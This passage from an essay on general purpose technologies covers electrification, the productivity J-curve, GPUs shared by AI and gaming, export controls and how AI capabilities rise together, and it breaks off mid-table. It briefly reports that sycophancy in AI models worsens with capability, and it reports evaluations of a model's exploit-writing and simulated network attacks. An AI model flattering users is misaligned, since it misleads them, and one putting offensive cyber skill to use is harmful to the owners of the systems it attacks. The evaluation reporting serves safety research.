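Unit drive also needed machine tools that could take a motor, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their products. It needed cheap power from utilities as well. Steam turbines produced electricity cheaply only on a large scale, so utilities needed many customers before they could cut prices, but many customers were waiting for lower prices. This is the stalemate in Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model. The Detroit Edison Company, a seller of the core technology, tackled it in 1905 by paying for part of the complement. It offered to lend factories motors and to do the engineering and installation for free.

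David and Wright attribute the slow adoption before the 1920s mostly to old factories that still worked. Replacing them early would have lost money, so many owners waited until they had some other reason to build. The investment boom of the 1920s gave them one, and many of the new plants had a single storey with the machines in a line.

Higher wages also contributed to the surge. The war and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher, relative to general prices, than a decade earlier. This gave employers a strong reason to get more from each worker. Either electricity or higher wages could explain why productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups. Better evidence for electricity is that output per unit of capital rose most in the industries that electrified most, since higher wages alone would normally lead firms to use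 more capital per unit of output.

Not every new source of power is delayed like this. When factories changed from water to steam earlier in the nineteenth century, they kept the same shafts and belts, and Devine finds no reorganisation like the later one.

### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising a business takes working time, and national statistics mostly don't count the result as output. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, argue that this makes a general purpose technology at first look less productive than it is, and later look more productive than it is.

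A hypothetical firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit a year. For three years, ten of them stop producing and redesign the firm's procedures around a new technology. Their work is worth ten units a year, and each year of it raises the firm's annual output by five units from the following year on. In year 4, the ten return to production.

| Year | Measured output | Uncounted redesign work | True output | Measured growth | True growth |
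|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | | |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 100 | −10% | 0% |
| 2 | 95 | 10 | 105 | 5.6% | 5% |
| 3 | 100 | 10 | 110 | 5.3% | 4.8% |
| 4 | 115 | 0 | 115 | 15% | 4.5% |

Measured output dips and then climbs past its starting point, roughly in the shape of a J, and output per worker follows the same path because the number of workers is constant. Measured growth is far too low in year 1 and far too high in year 4. Statisticians who try to separate productivity from investment also wrongly credit all of the extra 15 units in year 4 to productivity, when part of it is the return on an investment they never counted.

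Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that counting this hidden investment would raise the level of American productivity by 11.3% at the end of 2004 and by 15.9% at the end of 2017. Most of the effect comes from software. The figures are uncertain because they infer the hidden investment partly from companies' share prices, which can also reflect market power or optimism.

Productivity may also actually fall, rather than only appear to fall in the statistics. In the model in *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, people leave production to develop complements, and growth picks up only once enough complements exist. The length of this delay varies. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, find that the productivity slowdown was stronger in the computer era than during electrification, so the dates of electrification are a poor guide to the timing of other technologies.

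### Whether AI follows the pattern

Companies are adopting AI quickly, but most don't report an effect on profit. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, up from 27% a year earlier. Eight in ten respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, but only 37% reported any effect on operating profit. That is about the same as the 39% that PPC Land's *Most companies still pilot AI programs despite widespread adoption* gives for the previous edition.

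This looks like the factory that bought a motor and kept its shafts, but there are other explanations. The 37% includes every respondent who reported any effect, so it would stay the same if a firm's gain grew from 1% to 10%. If competing firms all cut their costs, customers may get the benefit through lower prices. And most of those who reported an effect in 2025 put it below 5% of profit, which few managers can attribute to one cause with much confidence.

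According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. For example, if writing code is 36% of the work of a release and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, a release takes 0.64 + 0.36/2.8, or about 77%, of the time it took before, so a team can make 30% more releases. Testing, reviewing and deciding what to build still take as long as before, and firms would have to reorganise those steps to gain more. Reorganisation would do less to increase downloads, since people have only so much use for new software.

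AI adoption is much lower among American firms in general than in McKinsey's sample. In US Census Bureau surveys that asked the same question each time, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures in the Minneapolis Federal Reserve's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). ICTbusiness' *AI Adoption Outruns Financial Returns* reports that almost nine in ten of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations that regularly use AI. The Census Bureau's figure covers many small firms, while 36% of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with revenue above $1 billion. The Census Bureau's increase is equivalent to about six points a year, twice the pace at which motors spread in their fastest decade. But a firm can count as an AI user after changing very little, while the motors' share rose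 only when someone installed them.

All of this fits the early part of a J-curve, but it would also fit a technology whose benefits stay modest, because both begin with high spending and little return. A better test is whether firms that have reorganised their work around AI pull ahead of similar firms that have only bought the tools. If they don't, the comparison with electricity is much weaker.

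### A technology that helps to build its complements

AI can help build its own complements, unlike a motor, which could not redesign a factory. AI can write the software that connects it to a firm's records, draft new procedures and help train staff. Since software made up most of the hidden investment in the computer era, the wait for AI's complements could be much shorter.

How much AI shortens the wait depends on the slowest complement. If a firm needs four years to develop software and then six to replace equipment and renegotiate contracts, AI that does the first job in one year cuts the wait from ten years to seven. Old plants would delay a factory owner today much as they did in 1910. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports a possible sign of this in its survey, where 12% of respondents were scaling agents in information technology and only 3% in manufacturing,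 though the gap may partly reflect that many firms don't manufacture anything.

AI might also need fewer complements. Energy was at most about 3% of a factory's costs, and replacing a steam engine with a motor could save only part of that, so most of the gain had to come from reorganisation. Wages are a far larger cost in many businesses. If they are half of a firm's costs and AI does a tenth of the work at negligible expense, the firm saves 5% without reorganising anything. This seems the better reason to expect a shorter wait, but it depends on AI doing whole jobs reliably enough that people don't have to spend the saved time checking its work.

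### Changing the order of effects

By working on complements early, people can change which technology has its main effect first, even if they can't change which arrives first. In the earlier example with five technologies, the hazard, H, arrived in year 8 and the protective technology, P, in year 9. If each then needs six years of work on complements, H has its main effect in year 14 and P in year 15. But if people start on P's complements three years before P exists, P has its main effect in year 12, two years before H. For a vaccine, this early work might mean training staff and building cold storage before anyone knows the final formula.

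People can also delay H's complements, for example by refusing licences or making users liable for damage. This is often easier than stopping the invention, because a use that needs thousands of firms to reorganise, such as replacing workers across a whole economy, gives a government many chances to intervene. But the complement must be one that P doesn't need. Cheap electricity helped every sort of factory, and cheaper computer chips serve many uses, so holding back either would delay both H and P.

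None of this does much against a harm that one small group could cause, because someone who wants to release an engineered pathogen doesn't need an industry to reorganise. In the example, H would then take effect in year 8, as soon as it exists, and P could not take effect before year 9 even if all its complements were ready. Protection often depends on wide adoption as well, since a vaccine can't stop an epidemic if few people take it. Early work on complements still shortens the time people are exposed to such a hazard, but putting protection first would require changing when the technologies are invented.

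## Hardware shared by AI, games, cryptocurrency and science

Computer chips are a shared precursor of AI, video games, cryptocurrency and much of science. For years one kind of chip, the graphics processing unit (GPU), served all four. Slowing a shared precursor leaves the gaps between later technologies unchanged, so whether anyone can slow AI alone depends on how much of the hardware is still shared.

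### The same sum a million times

A computer stores a three-dimensional scene as a large set of points. To turn an object, it multiplies each of the object's points by the same 4 × 4 grid of numbers, which takes 16 multiplications and 12 additions per point. A million points need 16 million multiplications, and each point can be calculated independently of the others. An ordinary processor has a few fast cores, which suit steps that depend on one another. A GPU has hundreds or thousands of slower cores that work on different points at once.

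Neural networks, the basis of most modern AI, need very similar arithmetic. Each unit in a network multiplies its inputs by numerical weights and adds the results. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so running 100 images through it takes 100 million multiplications. A weather simulation divides the atmosphere into cells and applies the same equations to each. Cryptocurrency miners put a number through a fixed scrambling function, check whether the result meets a target, and try another number if it doesn't.

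The four uses differ in how exact the numbers must be. A slightly wrong colour does no harm in a game, and neural networks work with even rougher values, but rounding errors can build up in a long scientific simulation. Cryptocurrency mining uses only whole numbers. These differences later made it worthwhile to design separate chips.

### From games to neural networks

Gamers paid for the early development of graphics chips. Nvidia launched the GeForce 256 in 1999 and marketed it as the first GPU. Scientists soon wanted to use such cards for other calculations, but at first they had to represent their data as images. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, software that lets people program its GPUs in a version of C, an ordinary programming language. It ran on gaming cards, so any student who owned one could try it.

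In 2009 Rajat Raina, Anand Madhavan and Andrew Ng at Stanford reported that a GPU could train some neural networks up to 70 times faster than an ordinary processor. Three years later Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won an image-recognition contest with a network now called AlexNet. The right label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the images, against 26.2% for the runner-up. They trained it in under a week on two GTX 580 gaming cards, which cost about $500 each at launch in 2010.

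Graphics cards were probably not strictly necessary for this breakthrough. Also in 2012, a team at Google trained a network with a billion connections on 1,000 machines with ordinary processors. A year later, researchers at Stanford trained a network of the same size on three machines with graphics cards. Ordinary processors were therefore an alternative, but few universities could afford enough of them. AlexNet also needed 1.2 million labelled photographs, which nobody had collected a few years earlier. Without games, the breakthrough would probably have come later, but nobody can say how much later.

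### How cryptocurrency left the shared chip

Bitcoin miners began using graphics cards in 2010 and switched from 2013 to custom chips that can only compute Bitcoin's hash function. Ethereum, a cryptocurrency launched in 2015, used a function that constantly reads from a large block of memory, which gave custom chips less of an advantage. Its miners kept buying graphics cards, and gamers faced shortages in 2017 and again in 2021. Nvidia's investors couldn't easily tell sales to miners from sales to gamers, and in 2022 the American securities regulator fined the company $5.5 million for failing to disclose how much mining had contributed to its gaming revenue.

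In 2021 Nvidia tried to separate gaming from cryptocurrency mining by releasing the RTX 3060 with software that recognised Ethereum mining and roughly halved its speed. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally published a driver without the limit, and by 2022 miners had tools that removed it from most cards. The two uses separated instead when Ethereum stopped using mining on 15 September 2022, which left its miners with little reason to buy graphics cards.

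By then some chips were built specifically for AI. Google had been using processors designed for neural networks in its data centres since 2015. In 2017 Nvidia gave its V100 chip "tensor cores", which multiply small grids of numbers in one step.

### The hardware lottery

AlexNet succeeded on chips that engineers had designed for something else. Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that such luck has often decided which research ideas succeed. An idea wins the lottery if it does well because it suits the available hardware and software, even though it is no better than its rivals.

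Suppose two methods are equally good, and each experiment has a 10% chance of a striking result. The first runs 20 times faster on existing chips, so researchers can test it 20 times in the time it takes to test the second once. The first then has an 88% chance of producing at least one striking result (1 − 0.9²⁰), and the second has a 10% chance. Most people would conclude that the first method is better.

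Hooker expects specialised chips to make it more expensive to leave the "beaten path" in research. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies this to transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Chips optimised for transformers might lead researchers to neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage over several steps. The risk is real, but existing chips can run such models. Google demonstrated an experimental one in May 2025.

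The argument is hard to test because nobody can know how a neglected idea would have done on better-suited chips. The best evidence comes from ideas that failed and then succeeded when the hardware changed. Neural networks are one example, but their training data improved at the same time, so hardware doesn't fully explain their success.

Researchers can also influence the hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they write algorithms for new kinds of chip before those chips are widely available, which also helps create a market for the chips. Google's processors show that a successful idea can get its own chips, but an unproven one has more trouble attracting the funding. Someone who wants a different approach to AI to come first may therefore have to pay for its chips as well as its research.

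### From gamers' money to AI's

AI used to depend on chips that gamers paid for. The table shows how Nvidia's revenue has changed since.

| Period | Total revenue | Share from data centres | Share from games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2016 | $5.0 billion | 7% | 56% |
| Quarter to July 2020 | $3.9 billion | 45% | 43% |
| Quarter to October 2025 | $57.0 billion | 90% | 8% |
| Quarter to July 2026 | $96.2 billion | 92% | under 8% |
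| Quarter to October 2026 | $115.8 billion | 93% | under 8% |

The first two rows come from NVIDIA's earlier accounts. For October 2025, the data-centre figure comes from NVIDIA and the games figure from TweakTown's *NVIDIA's GeForce RTX and RTX AI PC revenue hits $4.3 billion*. In the quarter to July 2026, NVIDIA's revenue was $89.0 billion from data centres and $7.2 billion from "edge computing" (NVIDIA, 2026). The second category combines gaming with robotics and PCs, according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia Revenue Soars 106% to $96.2 Billion in Q2 on AI Boom*, so games alone brought in less than $7.2 billion. The last row comes from NVIDIA's results for the following quarter.

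Nvidia spent $7.1 billion on research and development in the quarter to July 2026, almost as much as its edge computing revenue. Sales to gamers could no longer pay for that research, and new gaming cards now benefit from work that AI customers fund. The data-centre figure includes chips for scientific supercomputers, so it somewhat overstates AI's share.

### What the other users gained and lost

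Gamers now compete with AI companies for memory. AI chips use stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which Micron, a manufacturer, has said takes about three times as much silicon as ordinary memory for the same capacity. A factory that switches 30 wafers to high-bandwidth memory therefore gives up 30 units of ordinary memory to make about 10 units of high-bandwidth memory. In December 2025 Micron announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand so it could supply larger customers in faster-growing fields.

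Nvidia's commitments to buy future supply also rose, from $279 billion to $390 billion in the three months to October 2026, mainly because of long-term memory contracts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Its edge computing revenue still grew by 42% in a year, so AI has not driven gaming hardware off the market. Higher card prices can also raise revenue, however, and the figure doesn't show how many gamers got a card.

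Bitcoin miners and AI companies now compete more for electricity than for chips. Bitcoin miners' chips are useless for AI, but their sites are valuable because they already have large grid connections. In 2024 the mining company Core Scientific agreed to provide about 200 megawatts of capacity for 12 years to CoreWeave, which began as an Ethereum miner and now rents out GPUs for AI.

Scientists gained faster chips, but some newer ones are slower at high-precision arithmetic. Many simulations use 64-bit numbers, which hold about 16 decimal digits, while AI chips increasingly work with 16, 8 or even 4 bits. By Nvidia's figures, the standard circuits of its 2022 H100 chip perform about 34 trillion 64-bit operations a second, compared with about 1.3 trillion for Blackwell Ultra, an AI chip from 2025.

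One way to compensate is to get a rough answer with low-precision numbers and then correct it. Suppose a scientist wants to solve 7x = 10 but can calculate 1/7 only to two digits, as 0.14. The first answer is 10 × 0.14 = 1.4. Since 7 × 1.4 is 9.8, which is 0.2 short of 10, the scientist adds 0.2 × 0.14 to get 1.428. Another round gives 1.42856, and the true value is 1.428571... Only the shortfall needs precise arithmetic, while the slow part of the work can use rough numbers. This can fail on a large system of equations if small errors in the input change the answer a lot.

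Another way is to split each precise number into short pieces. To find 1,234 × 5,678 with two-digit multiplication, a computer can multiply 12 and 34 by 56 and 78, shift the four results into place and add them, which gives exactly 7,006,652. This takes four multiplications instead of one, so it saves time only if the short ones are more than four times as fast, as they often are on AI chips. The method works well for multiplying large grids of numbers, but many simulations spend most of their time on other operations.

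Low precision is a design choice that chipmakers can reverse. Nvidia's Rubin chips, which began shipping in 2026, return to about 33 trillion 64-bit operations a second. Scientists can get chips with this capability as long as the maker thinks their needs are worth the space on the silicon.

### Export controls as a test

The United States has tried to use export controls to restrict China's access to AI chips without banning gaming cards. The first version, in October 2022, covered chips that both calculated and exchanged data with other chips at high speed. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept most of the calculating speed but exchanged data more slowly. Export Compliance Daily reports that officials designed a new threshold in 2023 to cover these two chips.

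The 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), dropped the test of connection speed. It uses a chip's "total processing performance" (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The strictest controls apply to a chip with

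- a TPP of at least 4,800, or
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.

Without the second condition, a buyer could replace one chip that scores 4,800 with three that score 1,600 each. A lower tier covers some weaker chips. Gaming chips are exempt from both tiers if they score below 4,800 and the maker neither designs nor markets them for data centres.

Nvidia's best gaming card of the time, the RTX 4090, performs about 661 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 5,285. This is 10% above the limit.

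| Chip | TPP | Density | Treatment for China under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 D | 4,707 | 7.7 | Exempt as a gaming chip |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 8.7 | Exporter must notify the government first |
| H100 | 15,832 | 19.4 | Licence needed, normally refused |

The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the notification requirement to affect only "a small number of high-end gaming chips". Officials had some reason for concern, since news outlets reported in late 2023 that Chinese workshops were rebuilding RTX 4090 cards for use in AI servers. That December Nvidia launched the RTX 4090 D for China, with 11% fewer cores, and said it was about 5% slower in games. The card's density is well above 5.92, and at this level the rule separates AI chips from gaming chips by how the company sells them, so a data-centre chip with the same specifications would need a licence.

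Nvidia's next card for China separated AI from gaming better. The RTX 5090 D, released in January 2025, had 29% less AI performance than the standard RTX 5090, which put its TPP just below 4,800. Reviewers found it almost as fast in games. That August, Nvidia replaced it with a version with 24 gigabytes of memory instead of 32. Cutting memory separates the two uses less well than cutting tensor core performance, because games need memory too.

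The controls have done little harm to Chinese gamers, but they are a poor test of whether such controls can avoid harming science. The 2022 rule restricted supercomputers as well as AI chips because both can help to design weapons, so Chinese scientists' loss of access to fast chips was partly intended.

Blocking shipments also did not stop Chinese companies from using the chips, because they could rent them abroad. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that rented foreign capacity could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026.

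A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses this route. Exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). That equals about 750 H100s (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). The same limit applies to companies from Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo. Chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence now, with an exception for American companies there. This brings the number of countries covered to about 45 (Legal 500, *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0*, 2026).

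Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) notes that the thresholds for individual chips did not change. But the new rule also depends on how people use the chips. It exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops. National Law Review mentions no such exemption for scientific simulation.

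### Slowing AI alone, in 2010 and now

In 2010, nobody could have slowed AI by restricting chips without also slowing games. The GTX 580 cards that later trained AlexNet each have a total processing performance (TPP) of about 51, roughly 1% of today's limit. A limit low enough to cover them would have covered every good gaming card on sale. Governments also had no separate AI industry to regulate, since researchers bought their cards from the same shops as gamers.

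Today a government could slow the largest AI projects with little harm to games, because those projects need thousands of specialised chips in a few large buildings, while a gamer needs one graphics card. Games might benefit at first because memory would become cheaper, but they would suffer later if lower revenue from AI led Nvidia to spend less on research. Bitcoin would be almost unaffected, and its miners might get cheaper electricity.

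Science is the hardest of these uses to separate from AI because large simulations run on the same chips, often in similar numbers. Governments could license supercomputers for scientific work, and they already pay for many of them. They would then have to check that a machine approved for climate research wasn't also being used to train a neural network. Such checks seem feasible for a few dozen national laboratories but much harder for every company that rents computing.

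Limits on large computing clusters would mainly affect AI and science, while limits on the factories that make advanced chips would also affect phones, games and hospitals. Either restriction would affect AI as a whole, because one training run tends to improve many capabilities together.

Even the separation between gaming and AI hardware will last only if officials keep updating the rules. Between 2010 and 2022, the TPP of Nvidia's best gaming card rose about a hundredfold, partly because the company added tensor cores. If that growth continues, ordinary gaming cards will pass the limit of 4,800, and officials will have to raise it or restrict those cards. Raising it would let AI developers buy more capable cards and again build small clusters from gaming hardware.

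## How closely AI capabilities rise together

A single training run usually improves an AI model's mathematics, programming and writing together, so a developer who wants one capability may have to accept the others. This limits developers' control over the order of progress more when training for one skill also improves another. If the skills improve together only because developers train for all of them at once, developers could stop training for one of them.

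### Why one training run teaches many skills

Language models are first trained on a single task, predicting the next word of a text. Internet text includes people arguing about politics, solving equations and recalling history, so a model must improve at many things to predict all of it well. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) describes how researchers came to see this. In 2018, one group proposed turning tasks such as summarising and drawing inferences into questions and answers, which a model can complete word by word. A year later, another group found that larger models trained on internet text seemed to improve at all of these tasks.

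A model also uses many of the same weights for different subjects. For example, keeping track of what a name refers to helps with contracts, novels and computer programs. A network of limited size can predict more text if it learns one way of doing this and reuses it across subjects, so further training in one subject may change how the model handles others.

Developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes its successful approaches more likely. Code and mathematics suit this method because a computer can check many of the answers. Some of what the model learns, such as dividing a task into steps and going back after a mistake, should help with other tasks, but how far the training carries over is an open question.

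### One component behind most of the scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks on which researchers score models. Researchers often use principal component analysis to see whether models that do well on one benchmark also do well on others. This method treats each model as a point in a space with one axis for each benchmark. The first component is the direction in which the points are most spread out, and the first component's share of the variance is the fraction of the total spread that lies along that direction. The second component is the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first.

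If scores are equally spread out on each of k benchmarks, and every pair of benchmarks has the same positive correlation, r, the first component's share is

(1 + (k − 1)r)/k.

With four benchmarks, a correlation of 0.9 gives a share of 92.5%. If the benchmarks are unrelated, the share is only 25%.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied the method to 77 models. The first component, which the paper calls general capability, was a weighted average of all the benchmarks. The second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mainly programming. Together the three accounted for about 97% of the variance. The models had only been through the first stage of training, so later reinforcement learning can't explain the pattern.

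Several later studies also found one large component. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, uses data from late 2025. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) compares models from different periods. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) has a larger sample, and *AGC-Bench* (2026) covers only creative tasks, such as storytelling. The last two use factor analysis, a closely related method.

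| Study | Models | Tests | Share of the first component or factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 benchmarks | Nearly 80% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks created since 2023 | About 50% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 75% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 creative domains | 81.5% |

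For comparison, Krakauer gives a typical share of 40% to 60% for human intelligence tests. Epoch AI's figure is probably lower than the others because its benchmarks are varied, ranging from graduate-level science questions to understanding video. Epoch AI also filled in many missing scores using similar models, which may make the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

Epoch AI named its second component "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models score highest on it. Models with high Claudiness do well at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and less well at vision and some advanced mathematics. The component is barely larger than what chance would produce. In Krakauer's data, the second component accounts for about 7% of the variance and separates harder mathematics and science from simpler mathematics and programming.

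The studies therefore agree much more about the first component than about the second. Researchers also find different numbers of factors. Ruan and colleagues cite one earlier study that found a single factor and another that found three. *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to test sets that cover too few kinds of ability.

Epoch AI uses the first pattern to give each model a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, which places models and benchmarks on one scale. If C is a model's capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty and a is how steeply scores rise with capability, the expected score is

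1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

Epoch AI's capability index now covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to its *Included benchmarks*. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI also calculates separate indexes for mathematics, software and cyber ability, and a model can score 160 in mathematics but only 155 overall.

### Newer and larger models

Benchmarks rank AI models in similar orders partly because the models compared include both old and new ones. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 between those in different categories. But one of the benchmarks covers models from 2019 to 2025, and models that far apart in time would rank in the same order on almost any test.

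Size has a similar effect. Kearns found that the main factor in a public leaderboard's results seems to be a stand-in for model size. This factor disappeared in a statistical model that treated size separately, and that model predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than a rival method did. This fits Ruan and colleagues' finding that, within each model family, general capability rose by about the same amount with every doubling of training computation.

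A developer who only makes a model bigger will therefore improve nearly all of its capabilities at once. But developers also choose the training data, and these studies don't show what would happen if a developer trained a model for one skill and neglected another.

### Which safety scores rise with capability

If safety always rose with general capability, faster AI progress would make models safer without any separate effort. *Safetywashing* (2024), by Ren and colleagues, tested whether it does by comparing each model's combined score on capability benchmarks with its scores on safety benchmarks. Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability or the computation used in training.

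| Relation to general capability | Areas of safety |
|---|---|
| Rise with it | Alignment, truthfulness, supervising AI on difficult tasks, resisting a fixed set of misleading inputs |
| Only weakly related | Bias, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy), resisting attacks that adapt to the model |
| Get worse as it rises | Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), weaponisation risk |

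Raising a score that would rise anyway does little to help safety advance faster than capability. The areas in the last row most need separate work, because general progress makes them worse. But the areas in the first row may still need work, despite the correlations. Developers may have made each larger model more truthful through separate effort, in which case truthfulness would stop rising if that effort stopped. Ren and colleagues also conclude that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide to safety research, but correlations between scores can't support that claim.

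Cyber ability is one form of weaponisation risk, and researchers have since measured it in much more detail.

### Where Mythos Preview's cyber ability came from

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it at first released only to selected partners because of the model's skill at attacking computer systems. Anthropic's own account, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), says the company "did not explicitly train" the model for this. It attributes the skill to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at repairing flaws.

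Mythos Preview was much better than an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, at turning flaws in the Firefox browser into exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to make a computer do something it shouldn't. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts when Anthropic tested it, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in the same test. Mythos Preview also found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model can't have memorised this flaw, because nobody had reported it.

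Outsiders can't easily check Anthropic's account of the training, and a company has some reason to present a dangerous skill as an unplanned by-product. The word "explicitly" also doesn't rule out indirect practice, because large collections of code contain many security flaws and their fixes. The account is still plausible, because writing an exploit requires reading code closely, making long plans and correcting many mistakes, and developers want an ordinary programming assistant to do all of these.

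The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) independently tested Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to attack, from first reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6.

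AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports results from May in which a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second simulated attack, which no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10 attempts. Neither network had active defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results don't show that the models could attack a well-defended system.

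AISI also measured the length of cyber tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, where length is the time a human expert would need. In February it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It derived a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks in general from the results of METR, a research non-profit. The rates could be similar because cyber ability comes mostly from general skill with software, or because companies trained models for both at a similar pace.

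### Correlation without coupling

Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at everything. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them.

Scores in two subjects can correlate perfectly even when the link between them is contingent. In an invented example, three developers spend $10 million, $20 million and $40 million on training, and each divides the money equally between mathematics and chemistry. Doubling the spending on a subject adds ten points in that subject and none in the other. The three models score 30, 40 and 50 in mathematics and 50, 60 and 70 in chemistry. The first principal component accounts for all of the variance in these scores, but the subjects aren't coupled, so any of the developers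 could stop paying for chemistry without lowering its model's mathematics score.

Skills can also be partly coupled. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued that a general factor in human test scores could arise without a general ability. Suppose a mind has 100 small, independent abilities and each test draws on 50 of them at random. Any two tests share about 25 abilities, so the correlation between their scores is about 0.5. With five tests, the first principal component explains about 60% of the variance in scores, which is as high as in typical human data.

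If AI models resemble Thomson's picture, developers can change the gap between two capabilities by training the abilities that only one of them needs. The same advice applies to technologies that share some prerequisites. In a fully deep world, there would be no abilities that only one capability needs.

Companies spend heavily on specialised training, such as reinforcement learning on tasks from particular industries. Epoch AI considers this spending better evidence for the contingent world than Claudiness is. Companies would have less reason to pay for such training if general improvement produced the same skills. But specialised training may also improve other skills, and the spending doesn't show by how much.

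### Uneven profiles

Models do not always improve at every task together, as they would if a single ability determined every score. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic concentrated on agentic programming and that its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics.

Krakauer finds signs that benchmarks have become less closely related. For models from March 2023 to March 2024, the average correlation between four benchmarks was 0.90, and the first component explained 92% of the variance. For models from September 2024 onwards, the correlation was 0.43 and the first component explained 64%. By then companies had introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Selective gains in reasoning could explain the change, but the earlier group contains only eight models and the later group only four. Scores near the top of an old benchmark also differ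 very little, which can weaken correlations even if the underlying abilities are still closely related.

Cyber ability is itself uneven. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into an index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on this index (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), while GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead.

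The evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws is weaker. In May 2026, 21 large organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 average, but spending on the search had also risen sharply. In curl, a code library that people had already checked heavily with other AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

These two skills also improved at different times. In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and repairing flaws than at exploiting them. A month later, it announced a model that was good at both. One skill can therefore improve before a related one, but the gap may not last long.

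Uneven capability profiles mean that no single ability determines every score. Capabilities could still be strongly linked, since training for one skill could greatly improve another, though not by the same amount.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether its scores still follow general capability. If they did, general ability would be a better explanation for why capabilities rise together than separate training for each skill. But outsiders don't know what companies trained their models on, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for a model.

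A better experiment would change the training itself. Researchers could take several copies of one model and give half of them extra reinforcement learning on code, without any security tasks. The other half would get the same amount of extra next-word training on ordinary text. Researchers would then test all the copies on new cyber tasks.

Suppose every copy starts with a score of 40 in both code and cyber tasks, and the average results are as follows.

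| Extra training | Code | Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on code | 60 | 50 |
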